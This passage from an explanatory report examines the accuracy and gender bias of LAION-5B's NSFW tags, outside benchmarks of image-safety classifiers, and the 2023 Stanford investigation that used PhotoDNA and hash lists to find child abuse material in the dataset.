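The share of unsafe images can't be negative, so 7.96% cannot be the released tag's false positive rate on this dataset. The obvious explanation is that the tag came from the other model. The test images may also have contributed, since half of the safe ones were drawings. If drawings are easy to confuse with explicit art, they would have raised the false positive rate above that for ordinary web pictures. The 96.45% and 7.96% belong to a model that LAION had replaced, so they are not the error rates of LAION-5B's unsafe score.

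As an illustration, if the released tag had a false positive rate of 1% and the EfficientNet's recall of 96.45%, the 3% flag rate would imply a base rate of (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.9645 − 0.01), or about 2.1%, which is 123 million unsafe images. The tag would catch 118 million of them and miss 4.3 million. It would also flag 57 million safe images, so about a third of all flags would be wrong.

The 1% is an invented figure, and the recall is for the wrong model. The accuracy of 0.961 gives another way to estimate the errors because it relates recall to the false positive rate. The table below uses that relationship and assumes that the test results apply to the whole dataset.

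| False positive rate | Recall | Unsafe images in LAION-5B | Unsafe images missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 190 million | 14.8 million | 0% |
| 1% | 93.2% | 127 million | 8.6 million | 33% |
| 2% | 94.2% | 63 million | 3.7 million | 66% |

All three rows fit the published 96.1% accuracy and 3% flagged share. The number of unsafe images could be 63 million or three times that, and the flags could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Checking a random sample of a few thousand flagged images by hand would have determined the value in the last column.

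LAION's test of LAION-400M suggests that the bottom rows of the table are closer to the truth. People judged 0.35% of the 3,456 images in that sample to be unsafe. If the share were the same in LAION-5B, it would contain about 20 million unsafe images, and at most 12% of the 176 million flags could be correct, even if the classifier caught every unsafe image. The comparison is rough, because the sample had only 12 unsafe images and LAION-5B includes many more languages. The definition of unsafe may also have changed, since the new classifier counts "sexy" pictures as NSFW and the people who labelled the earlier sample may have counted them as safe.

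Beaumont calls the threshold of 0.5 "pretty conservative" and points out that users can trade precision against recall by changing it. *DataComp* (2023), a project that built a larger dataset, retrained the classifier on the same 682,000 images and set its threshold at 0.1.

### Why LAION tagged the images instead of removing them

As with LAION-400M, LAION tried to remove illegal images before release and left legal but offensive images in the dataset with their tags. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 after the Stanford investigation.

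Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to support research on dataset curation and let users choose which images to use. They also argued that because companies had trained their best-known image models on private collections, outsiders could not tell whether a model's bad behaviour came from its data. With an open dataset, outsiders could train models on filtered and unfiltered versions and compare the results, but only if the unfiltered version existed.

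The plan also depended on users. Schuhmann and colleagues asked visitors to the search page to report content that the taggers had missed, and asked developers to state which subsets and tagged images they had trained their models on. The team followed its own advice when it trained OpenAI's image generator GLIDE on LAION data to make pictures of people. It left out images tagged NSFW and captions containing common slurs, and described these steps in the appendix.

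In its datasheet for LAION-5B, which follows the questionnaire that Q16 is named after, LAION tells developers not to put models trained on the unmodified dataset into production, because this would be "neither safe nor responsible". LAION also rules out using the dataset for military purposes, surveillance or decisions about people.

The licence does not enforce any of this. LAION again chose a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, despite the 2021 audit's request for a research-only one. LAION says in its announcement that the licence "poses no particular restriction". One of the sponsors was Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the paper presents Stable Diffusion as evidence of the dataset's value.

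The advice seems to have been sincere, but a company could ignore it without breaking any of LAION's terms. A research-only licence might not have stopped companies that were willing to take a legal risk, though it would have given LAION some way to act against misuse.

### The warning about the tags and the confidence in them

Schuhmann and colleagues warn in the paper that automated filters are "far from perfect" and that harmful images are likely to get through. In the datasheet, they advise against relying on the tags to create a safe subset for production. Later in the same appendix, however, they write that the tags "filter out almost all the unsafe results", which they say gives confidence that a generative model trained on the data will not produce "unexpectedly unsafe images". The release announcement contains the same sentence, along with a warning that disturbing content may still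 appear in safe mode.

Both statements can be true, because removing "almost all" of the unsafe images from a very large dataset can still leave many. In the illustration with 1% false positives and 96.45% recall, filtering reduces the unsafe share from 2.1% to 0.08%, or about one image in 1,300. A person browsing random images in safe mode might never notice the remaining unsafe images, but a model trained on the filtered dataset would still have 4.3 million of them to learn from.

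The evidence for the confident statement was that anyone could switch on safe mode in the search page and see the unsafe results disappear. This is a weak test because the search and the unsafe score both depend on CLIP embeddings. An explicit picture that CLIP does not recognize as explicit may get a low unsafe score and also fail to appear in a search for explicit content, so visitors are least likely to find the images that the tag misses. A better test would have had people check a random sample of images that passed the filter.

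Later evidence supports the warning. *DataComp* filtered its collection of 12.8 billion pairs with the retrained classifier and a text filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) estimates that about 130 million pairs from websites categorized as NSFW remained. Not every image on such a website is explicit, so the filters could have missed far fewer explicit images.

### Ethics review

Schuhmann and colleagues report two outside checks. The University of Washington's Human Subjects Division told them that the project did not need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects people who take part in research, because the team did not interact with the people in the pictures and the data was already public. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, also conducted an ethics review and found no serious issues.

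The university's decision shows a gap in the rules for research on people. The rules exist mainly to protect participants from what researchers do to them, and LAION did nothing to anyone directly. But when someone posts an intimate picture of another person without permission, the harm comes from the picture being public, and a dataset can spread it further. LAION acknowledges part of this problem in its datasheet. It followed the instructions that website owners had given to crawlers and treated this as the owners' consent, but it notes that people in the photographs may never have agreed to the upload. LAION did not notify these people, who could look for their pictures on the search page and ask LAION to remove the links only if they knew the dataset existed.

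According to NeurIPS (2022), its ethics reviews that year were meant to inform authors about concerns so that they could address them, not to punish or exclude papers. Reviewers could read the LAION-5B paper's warnings about offensive content and its advice to limit the data to research, but someone would have had to check the links to find out how well the filter for illegal images had worked.

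## Outside tests of NSFW classifiers, 2023 to 2026

LAION measured its classifiers' errors mostly on images it had collected and labelled itself. From 2023 on, other researchers tested the same classifiers on other images. They found that false alarms depended heavily on whether a photograph showed a woman. The share of unsafe images the classifiers missed varied with the kind of image and with what the testers counted as unsafe.

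### False alarms on ordinary photographs

Leu and colleagues ran three classifiers on photographs they assumed were safe, so they counted every flag as an error. The first was LAION's classifier, with a threshold of 0.7 instead of the 0.5 that LAION suggests. The second was Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety checker, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts, much as LAION-400M's tag used a list of words. The third, NSFW-CNN, works from the pixels and sorts images into five classes. It flagged an image only if its "porn" score was above 0.7.

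The photographs came from two collections in which people had recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of everyone shown. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains images and alt-text scraped from the web, so it resembles LAION's data. MSCOCO is a widely used research collection of labelled photographs. Leu and colleagues took about 11,000 images from each and, for comparison, 11,685 from PASS, a collection without people.

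| Share of images wrongly flagged | LAION's classifier | Stable Diffusion's checker | NSFW-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people (PASS) | 0.009% | 1.1% | 0.09% |
| Women (GCC) | 18.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Men (GCC) | 0.66% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Women (MSCOCO) | 5.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Men (MSCOCO) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Lighter skin (GCC) | 8.4% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Darker skin (GCC) | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Age 0–14 (GCC) | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
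| Age 15–29 (GCC) | 12.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Age 30–64 (GCC) | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Age 65 and over (GCC) | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |

(The paper prints 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on PASS, but 10 flags in 11,685 images is 0.09%.)

LAION's classifier made one error on the images without people. It wrongly flagged 834 of the GCC photographs, a false positive rate of 7.5%, and about nine in ten of these were pictures of women. Most of the misflagged women were doing something ordinary, such as playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. Many of the misflagged men had features people tend to associate with women.

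Part of the gap may come from different definitions of NSFW. LAION trained its classifier to count "sexy" pictures as NSFW, while NSFW-CNN's flag doesn't include that class. Leu and colleagues treat every photograph as safe, but they mention that some had "a more sexually explicit tone", and flags on those might be correct under LAION's definition. The difference in definitions can't explain the flags on women eating or playing sports, though, and even on MSCOCO, images of women were flagged at six times the rate of images of men.

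The results also suggest that a large part of LAION-5B's 176 million flagged images could be ordinary pictures of women. This calculation assumes that 40% of the dataset's images show people. If the classifier misflags those images as often as it did in GCC, false alarms would make up 3% of the dataset, which is the entire flagged share. At the MSCOCO rate of 2.1%, they would make up slightly less than a third of the flags. Both estimates are on the low side because LAION's threshold of 0.5 flags more images than 0.7 does.

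### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. Leu and colleagues advise caution because they had eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people. LAION's classifier flagged only 20 images of darker-skinned people in GCC, but the difference there is still too large to be due to chance. However, Leu and colleagues don't break down skin tone by gender. If the lighter-skinned group included a larger share of women, that alone would have raised its rate.

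The age figures in the table above come from the paper's own table, which contradicts its text. According to the text, LAION's classifier misflagged images of children most often, and Stable Diffusion's checker misflagged images of people aged 15 to 29 most often. In the paper's table, the two groups are reversed. LAION's classifier misflagged 12.3% of the images of people aged 15 to 29 but only 1.2% (nine) of the images of children.

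Many of the misflagged pictures of children showed babies. Leu and colleagues suspect bare skin played a part but do not settle on a cause. The 9.1% for Stable Diffusion's checker may help explain why LAION found many harmless images among the entries its 2021 filter for illegal material had dropped. That filter relied on a similar tag, which may also have misflagged many pictures of children.

### What the heat maps showed

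Leu and colleagues also made heat maps showing which parts of an image led to a flag. For the two CLIP-based classifiers, they used RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. A region contributed to the flag if the score drops when it is hidden. For NSFW-CNN, they used Grad-CAM, which finds the influential regions using values computed inside the network.

The heat maps for LAION's classifier centred on faces in almost every picture, including the more revealing ones. In one photograph of a woman next to a man wearing much less, the woman's face contributed most. Bare skin seemed to matter less than it did for NSFW-CNN, whose heat maps often centred on hands and people eating.

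Stable Diffusion's checker wrongly flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and donuts, and in the donuts it responded mainly to the hole. Neither of the other classifiers flagged any picture that showed only food. Some of the checker's 17 concepts probably have embeddings close to those of similarly shaped objects. In pictures of people eating, the checker's heat maps centred on the food, while NSFW-CNN's centred on the mouth.

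The heat maps are selected examples, and they show which parts of a picture produce the score but not why. A classifier might respond to women's faces because most of the pornography in its training data shows women, or because CLIP already associates the two. Close-up portraits may also play a role, since a face fills most of the picture, leaving little else to respond to. Still, the maps fit the error rates. In a set of mostly ordinary photographs, there were 28 times as many false alarms per picture for women as for men, which would not happen if the classifier relied mainly on nudity.

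### What the errors remove from a dataset

Deleting every flagged image also deletes the false alarms, which are mostly pictures of women. The GCC sample has 7,069 images of men and 4,037 of women, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. Filtering it with LAION's classifier at a threshold of 0.7 would leave about 7,022 images of men and 3,289 of women, raising the ratio to 2.14 to 1. For MSCOCO, the ratio of men to women would rise only from 2.22 to 2.32.

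Leu and colleagues point out that models trained on unbalanced data can exaggerate the imbalance. An image generator that runs a similar classifier on its output loses pictures of women a second time. The check that LAION and *DataComp* used to compare captions with images adds to the losses from the NSFW filter. *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of *DataComp*'s data, found that this check removed entries about older women, younger men and LGBTQ+ people at higher rates than others.

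The bias also affects research that uses the classifiers for measurement. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an NSFW detector to compare how often image generators sexualize women and men, but warns that such detectors tend to flag more images of women. A difference in flag rates could therefore come from the generator, the detector or both.

Leu and colleagues say filters are necessary, and these findings are not a reason for dataset makers to stop using them. A user who knows about the bias can raise the threshold or have people check flagged images before deleting them. But raising the threshold lets more explicit images through, and the audit can't show how many.

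### Why the audit could not measure misses

Leu and colleagues did not measure recall because they knew of no large set of explicit images with reliable labels, and they had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material. Without recall, a low false positive rate is hard to judge. NSFW-CNN had few false positives for any group, but so would a classifier that flags almost nothing. LAION's classifier may also catch explicit pictures of women better than explicit pictures of men, for the same reason that it wrongly flags pictures of women more often, but the audit did not test this.

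In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error for three other classifiers. They tested the classifiers on 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit, 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt, and 143 works of contemporary art that social media platforms had censored. They counted all the art as safe.

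| Classifier | Pornography flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Censored art flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 95.8% | 8.0% | 34.7% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 94.7% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Private Detector | 72.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |

Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, had the fewest false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It would have looked like the best of the three if the test had included only art. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is simply more permissive about nudity. NudeNet did better overall because it caught far more pornography with about the same number of false alarms on WikiArt.

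The gender gap in this test was much smaller than the one Leu and colleagues found. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the WikiArt images of women and 5.5% of those of men, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged images of men slightly more often. All of these pictures showed nudes, so the classifiers had bare skin to respond to in images of both men and women. None of the three is LAION's classifier, so the test doesn't show whether LAION's would have a similar gap on nudes.

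### Misses on web images and AI-made images

Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, tested LAION-SAFETY on three labelled datasets. LAION-SAFETY is a LAION toolbox separate from the classifier behind LAION-5B's unsafe score. Its average recall across the labels was 97% on a dataset with two labels (safe and adult), 89% on one with three, and 81% on one with five. Much of the decline probably comes from the larger number of labels. With five, a classifier that calls a "porn" image "sexy" has made an error, even though a filter would remove the image either way.

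A later test, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), covered five conventional classifiers, including the one behind the unsafe score, and three vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and answer in words. The researchers searched LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, with 158 keywords for unsafe content. Three of them labelled the results by hand and set aside the unclear ones, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images in 11 categories.

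Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect classifier, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. These are the scores for the sexual category:

| Classifier | Web images | AI-made images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (vision-language model) | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.83 | 0.73 |
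| InstructBLIP (vision-language model) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| LAION's classifier | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA (vision-language model) | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |

LAION's classifier and NudeNet were trained on web images, and both did worse on AI-made ones. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-made images, did better on them. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers often missed explicit pictures that were in a painted style or arranged in grids of four or nine, a common layout in AI galleries. To check this, they made painted and grid versions of 17 photographs that the classifiers had recognized. Recognition generally declined as the painted style got stronger and the grids got finer. The sample was small, but the finding matters for newer datasets because AI image generators became popular only after LAION had collected its images.

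An F1 score is easy to overrate when most of the test images are unsafe. In a later study of the same category, *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026), 683 of the 1,054 images were unsafe. A program that flagged every image would have a precision of 65%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.79. LAION's classifier scored 0.74 on the web and AI-made images combined. It was still more useful than a program that flags everything, because it correctly passed some safe images, which F1 does not count. But the score is little help in predicting how the classifier would perform on a dataset in which 98% of the images are safe.

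The test may also overstate the accuracy of the CLIP-based classifiers, because its web images came from a LAION-5B search that also relies on CLIP and tends to miss the same explicit pictures.

Sexual and shocking images were the easiest to detect. Hate, harassment and self-harm were much harder, with average F1 scores below 0.6. Qu and colleagues report that Q16, LAION's second tagger, caught 69% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. GPT-4V caught 86% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both classified the same 58 hateful images as safe, including some with neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

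### Vision-language models as judges

GPT-4V had the best overall score in *UnsafeBench*, but it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images. At that price, tagging LAION-5B would have cost $117 million. GPT-4V's overall F1 also varied with the prompt, from 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether the image was safe or unsafe to 0.71 when it defined unsafe content and told the model to ignore its own definition.

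In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) instead trained smaller open models for the task. *LlavaGuard* takes a picture and a written policy, and returns a rating, a category and a reason. On 824 test samples covering nine categories, its larger version had a recall of 91%. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o had 56%, and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 had 0.6%, so it passed nearly every unsafe image. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe images that pass, so the published figures also allow an estimate of the false positive rates. By this estimate, *LlavaGuard* and GPT-4o both wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe samples. ImageGuard, another open model, caught 83% of the unsafe samples but wrongly flagged 41% of the safe ones.

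The published figures for OpenAI's moderation tool contradict each other. Its recall was 45%, and its false positive rate works out to about 11% from its balanced accuracy but nearly 40% from its precision.

*LlavaGuard* had an advantage in this test because its training data came from the same collection and followed the same definitions as the test data. Other researchers got lower results for it. In March 2026, Panchal and colleagues tested it on the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*, along with other classifiers and their own company's product, *KidsNanny*. The error rates below are calculated from the accuracy, F1 and precision figures in their paper.

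| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| *KidsNanny* | 89% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma-2 (Google) | 89% | 80% |
| *LlavaGuard* | 83% | 25% |
| Freepik | 76% | 21% |
| FalconsAI | 41% | 7% |

No classifier in the table did well on both measures. FalconsAI flagged few safe images but missed 59% of the unsafe ones, while ShieldGemma-2 flagged four in five safe images. The safe images in this set are harder than average, because most came up in a search for sexual content. All the classifiers marked about 99% of the PASS images, which show no people, as safe. This agrees with what Leu and colleagues found, and means that a low false positive rate on random web images may mostly reflect how many of them show no people. The comparison may have favoured *KidsNanny*, because the company was testing its own product.

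*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) included LAION's classifier in a larger comparison. On a set of explicit images it had an accuracy of 85%, compared with 44% for NudeNet, 88% for Microsoft's commercial service and 93% for GPT-4o. These accuracies are probably recall, because several classifiers that detect only weapons or violence scored exactly 0% on this set. They would have scored higher if it had included safe images, which they could have correctly passed. If so, LAION's classifier still caught most explicit images, but the test did not measure its false alarms. It also caught just 15% of violent images and no images of weapons, but LAION had not trained it to detect either.

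Xu and colleagues also built a harder test of 2,863 images, 77% of them AI-made. GPT-4o was 76% accurate on it, *LlavaGuard* 55% and LlamaGuard-3 48%. Their own model, *SafeVision*, did best at 91%, just as *LlavaGuard* had done best on the test its own developers designed.

### Hateful captions that image scores miss

The unsafe score depends only on the picture, and filtering by it leaves more than half of the hateful captions in the English part of LAION-5B. Birhane and colleagues also compared the score with the ratings of a hate speech detector, which rates a caption on whether it is hateful, targets a person or group, and is aggressive. The correlations were 0.23, 0.22 and 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.23 means that the unsafe score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the hatefulness rating.

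In the same audit, the detector gave a high rating to 0.30% of captions in LAION-400M and 0.34% (about 8 million) in the English part of the later LAION-5B. The difference is small but well outside the margin of error, and it held across nearly all of the files. Birhane and colleagues suggest that one reason could be LAION's lower cut-off for the match between caption and image, 0.28 instead of 0.3. Another could be that the larger dataset drew on worse parts of the web. They did not test either explanation. The detector's errors matter less for this comparison because it rated both datasets.

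Adding a text filter helps, but some explicit captions still get through. In a sample of 400,000 image-text pairs that passed *DataComp*'s image and text filters, *Who's in and who's out?* found 211 sexually explicit captions, which implies between 6.3 and 7.2 million in the full collection. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers read only English captions from websites a commercial service had classified as NSFW.

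Classifiers can also miss images that are unsafe because of the words in them. Panchal and colleagues selected 44 images whose safety depended mainly on their text, of which 25 were unsafe. *LlavaGuard* caught 56% of the unsafe images and ShieldGemma-2 caught 84%. *KidsNanny*, which reads the text with separate software, caught all 25, but with so few images its true detection rate could be noticeably lower.

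### Different definitions of "unsafe"

These tests do not measure the same thing, so the classifiers cannot be ranked across all of them. Riccio and colleagues count artistic nudes as safe, while Qu and colleagues judge a picture by its content, whatever its style. A classifier that passes a painting of a nude is right by the first standard but may be wrong by the second. A classifier's score could therefore rise on one test and fall on the other without the classifier becoming better or worse overall.

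The same label can also mean different things. Akyon and Temizel found that "sexy" includes explicit nudity in one of their datasets and excludes it in another. They argue for more detailed labels because a user may accept a low neckline but not lingerie. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of models that score AI-generated images, calls the concept of NSFW "inherently ambiguous and culturally contingent".

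Even people who work from the same written definitions disagree. The three researchers who labelled *UnsafeBench* reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This limits what a test can show, because a classifier's "error" on a disputed image may be a defensible label. The disagreement is probably concentrated in borderline images, so it matters less for plainly pornographic ones.

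Test conditions can change the result for a single model. ShieldGemma-2's developers report an F1 of 0.64 on the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*, while Panchal and colleagues report 0.77 and suggest that the threshold, the instruction or the selection of images may have differed. Results for LlamaGuard-3 vary far more. It caught 0.6% of unsafe images in Helff and colleagues' test but 89% of explicit images in Xu and colleagues' test. The two tests covered different kinds of content, and Xu and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each test set. Meta designed the model to check conversations between people and AI systems, so its results may depend more than other models' on how a tester presents the image.

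Developers have responded by letting users supply the definition. Helff and colleagues trained *LlavaGuard* on examples in which they changed the policy so that an unsafe image became acceptable, since a picture of cannabis, for instance, may be fine in one country but not in another. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, tests models on rules that change from one image to the next. Its model followed the current rule in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

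## The Stanford investigation of LAION-5B in 2023

The outside tests of NSFW classifiers used adult pornography, art and ordinary photographs, but not CSAM, which researchers in most countries may not collect. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied the misuse of online services, made the first count of such material in LAION-5B. On December 20, 2023, its chief technologist, David Thiel, reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION's tag had marked most of these images as sexual content, with high unsafe scores, but they were still in the dataset.

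### Warnings before the investigation

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their software might collect links to CSAM. It cites public chats on LAION's Discord server, where the engineer Richard Vencu wrote that there was no guarantee LAION had removed all such links and guessed that distributing one "can be deemed illegal". His remarks show that he knew of a general risk, not of particular images. In October 2021, Birhane and colleagues described some of the images in LAION-400M as plainly illegal.

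A more specific warning followed in August 2022, when someone reported a LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face because its caption seemed to describe child abuse. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead, but that they had removed the entry anyway because of the caption. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who came across the exchange, told 404 Media that the seven-month delay was "highly questionable". Developers had also been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

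After Champandard posted a warning about the problem, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none. A suspicious caption on a dead link is weak evidence, and few people could lawfully check a live one. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said in an interview that people may not search for such material and would have had to report any they came across, which he thought left the question "in limbo".

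Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, adds that NeurIPS reviewers raised severe ethical concerns about harmful and copyrighted content in LAION-5B. According to Gupta, the ethics reviewers still recommended accepting the paper because LAION would share the dataset anyway, and the conference gave it an award. LAION says the ethics review found no serious issues. Even if Gupta is right, raising concerns about harmful content in general is different from warning about CSAM specifically.

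LAION (2023) responded to the Stanford findings by citing the "rigorous filters" it had applied before release. It also said it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds CSAM online and has it removed. Thiel criticized LAION for apparently designing its filters without consulting any child safety experts.

### What limited the investigation

Thiel had worked in computer security for about ten years before joining Facebook, where he worked on problems such as sextortion and stalking. In June 2023 his group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Generative ML and CSAM* with Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse. The report covers how people were using image generators to make abuse images. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) explains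 that researchers at the time thought the generators combined what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children. If LAION-5B contained real abuse images, the generators might have learned from those too.

A tip from Champandard led Thiel to investigate LAION-5B in September 2023. The first links he checked matched no known CSAM. He then sampled the entries that seemed most likely to be illegal, and some of these matched.

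The team could not lawfully view the images to see whether a match was correct, and it had no copies of them because LAION-5B contains only links to images. It therefore submitted the web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognizes copies of known abuse images. The service fetched and checked the images, so nobody at Stanford had to download or look at them.

PhotoDNA can only check images that are still online, and about 30% of the links the team tried were dead. The service accepted five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken 37 years, and checking only the 176 million that LAION's classifier had flagged would have taken 13 months. Thiel had about three months, so he had to choose which images to check, and he checked hundreds of thousands.

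### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. When analysts at a child protection organization confirm that an image is CSAM, they can add its hash to a list so that other organizations can recognize copies without holding the image. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States, uses both cryptographic and perceptual hashes, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024).

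A cryptographic hash depends on every bit of the file. If a website resizes a picture or saves it again with stronger compression, the new file has a completely different hash, even if nobody could tell the two pictures apart. Cryptographic hashes therefore miss many copies. Their advantage is that chance matches practically never happen. MD5, a common type, has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Comparing 5.85 billion images with a list of 10 million hashes takes 5.85 × 10^16 comparisons, so the expected number of accidental matches is

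(5.85 × 10^16) / (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 1.7 × 10^−22

A match can still be wrong if an analyst has put a harmless image on the list by mistake.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. PhotoDNA first converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a standard size, as *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains, so a copy with a different resolution or slightly different colours still has a similar hash. The software matches similar hashes as well as identical ones, so, like a classifier, it will sometimes flag a harmless picture. Thiel thought such errors were unlikely but expected a few.

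| Image | Cryptographic hash | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a listed image | Match | Match |
| Listed image, resized or slightly recoloured | No match | Usually a match |
| Abuse image that nobody has reported | No match | No match, except by chance |
| Harmless image | Practically never a match | Rarely a match |

Neither kind can detect an abuse image that nobody has reported, because the lists contain only images that someone has found and examined. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) notes that PhotoDNA "recalls only known CSAM". Even a new photograph of a child who appears in listed images would normally go undetected.

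A classifier can flag new images, but training one directly on CSAM is a legal problem. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* therefore describes combining separate classifiers that developers can train legally, starting with ones for sexual activity and age. Error rates are hard to establish because testing on CSAM raises the same legal problem. According to *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, researchers have had to use unrealistic images or small sets that the authorities checked for them, and neither represents what is on the internet.

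### How the team searched

The team began with entries that had high unsafe scores and checked them with PhotoDNA. It sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which runs Canada's hotline for online sexual exploitation and is legally allowed to view such images. C3P's analysts could confirm a match, reject it, or report that they could not tell the person's age.

The team then widened the search to entries whose CLIP embeddings were similar to those of confirmed images, and checked these with PhotoDNA as well. This added hundreds of thousands of candidates, including some that the unsafe score had not ranked near the top. C3P's review was important here because any wrong match would have misdirected the search. In Thiel's example, a wrongly matched photograph of a toaster would have led the team to more photographs of toasters.

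Thorn's classifier rated images that PhotoDNA had not matched, and C3P reviewed those it rated highest. This was the only step that could identify unreported images. Thiel writes in the report's abstract that outside parties verified many new candidates in addition to the known images.

NCMEC also gave the team access to a list of cryptographic hashes, which the team compared with hashes stored in the dataset's files. LAION says it computed such hashes in March 2023 to prevent anyone from slipping false images into the dataset. The comparison could find only exact copies, but it did not require the images to be online.

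### What the counts mean

Reviewers outside the team confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected entries. The other 2,218 were not necessarily false alarms. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that C3P confirmed matches "where possible", and some images probably went offline before anyone could review them. In others, the person's age was unclear. The headline figure of "thousands of illegal pictures" in O'Brien and Hadero's article is therefore higher than the number confirmed.

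Other numbers also circulated. In its summary, Stanford refers to "hundreds" of known images, which leaves out the newly discovered ones. Gupta reports at least 1,679 instances. Stanford revised the report six times in the week after publication, which may partly explain the confusion.

These are counts of dataset entries, not of distinct images or children. The report says some images occurred repeatedly and calls this a particular problem because repetition reinforces the images of specific victims.

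The 3,226 identified entries make up about one in 1.8 million of the dataset. A random subset of 100 million entries would contain about 55 of them, 17 of which would be confirmed, and a random subset of one million would more likely than not contain none. Thiel concludes in the report that having a copy of the full dataset, even one downloaded in late 2023, "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images", as quoted by 404 Media. The confirmed count alone does not establish "thousands", so this conclusion depends on the suspected entries or on the assumption that the search missed many others. LAION later disputed that the number was so high.

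### Why the count is a minimum

The report calls its count a "significant undercount", for reasons listed by IT World Canada: the industry's hash lists are incomplete, some images had gone offline, the team did not have the images that LAION originally processed, and classifiers for unsafe content are not very accurate. "Undercount" best describes the 1,008 confirmed entries, because the 3,226 suspected entries could include some false alarms. The dataset could still contain more than 3,226 entries of CSAM in total.

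The effect of dead links is the easiest to estimate. If 30% of the links to CSAM were dead, the original number of links would be 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times the number of live ones. Thiel estimated an increase of 30 to 50% to account for dead links. But he also expected links to CSAM to disappear faster than other links, because organizations work to get the images removed. If half of them were dead, the original number would be twice the number of live ones.

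The other losses multiply with this one. As a rough approximation, ignoring the hash comparison that also covered dead links:

share found = share still online × share of those that the team checked × share of those that it recognized

With invented values of 70%, 90% and 80%, the team would have found about half of the CSAM, so the true number would be about twice the count. With 50%, 70% and 60%, it would have found about a fifth, and the true number would be nearly five times the count. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times the count. Only the share of dead links was measured, and that figure covers all the links the team checked, not CSAM links specifically.

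The Stanford team checked the most suspicious entries first, so the rate of illegal images among those entries can't be applied to the rest of LAION-5B. For example, if 3,226 images were found among 500,000 suspicious entries, applying that rate to the whole dataset would give an absurd 38 million. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) is therefore wrong to infer from the team's partial coverage that the dataset probably contains thousands of additional images.

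A random sample would have allowed a proper estimate, but at one suspected entry in 1.8 million, the team would have needed about 181 million entries to find 100. Checking them at five requests a second would have taken 14 months, and PhotoDNA would still have recognized only known images.

### The tag had flagged most of the images

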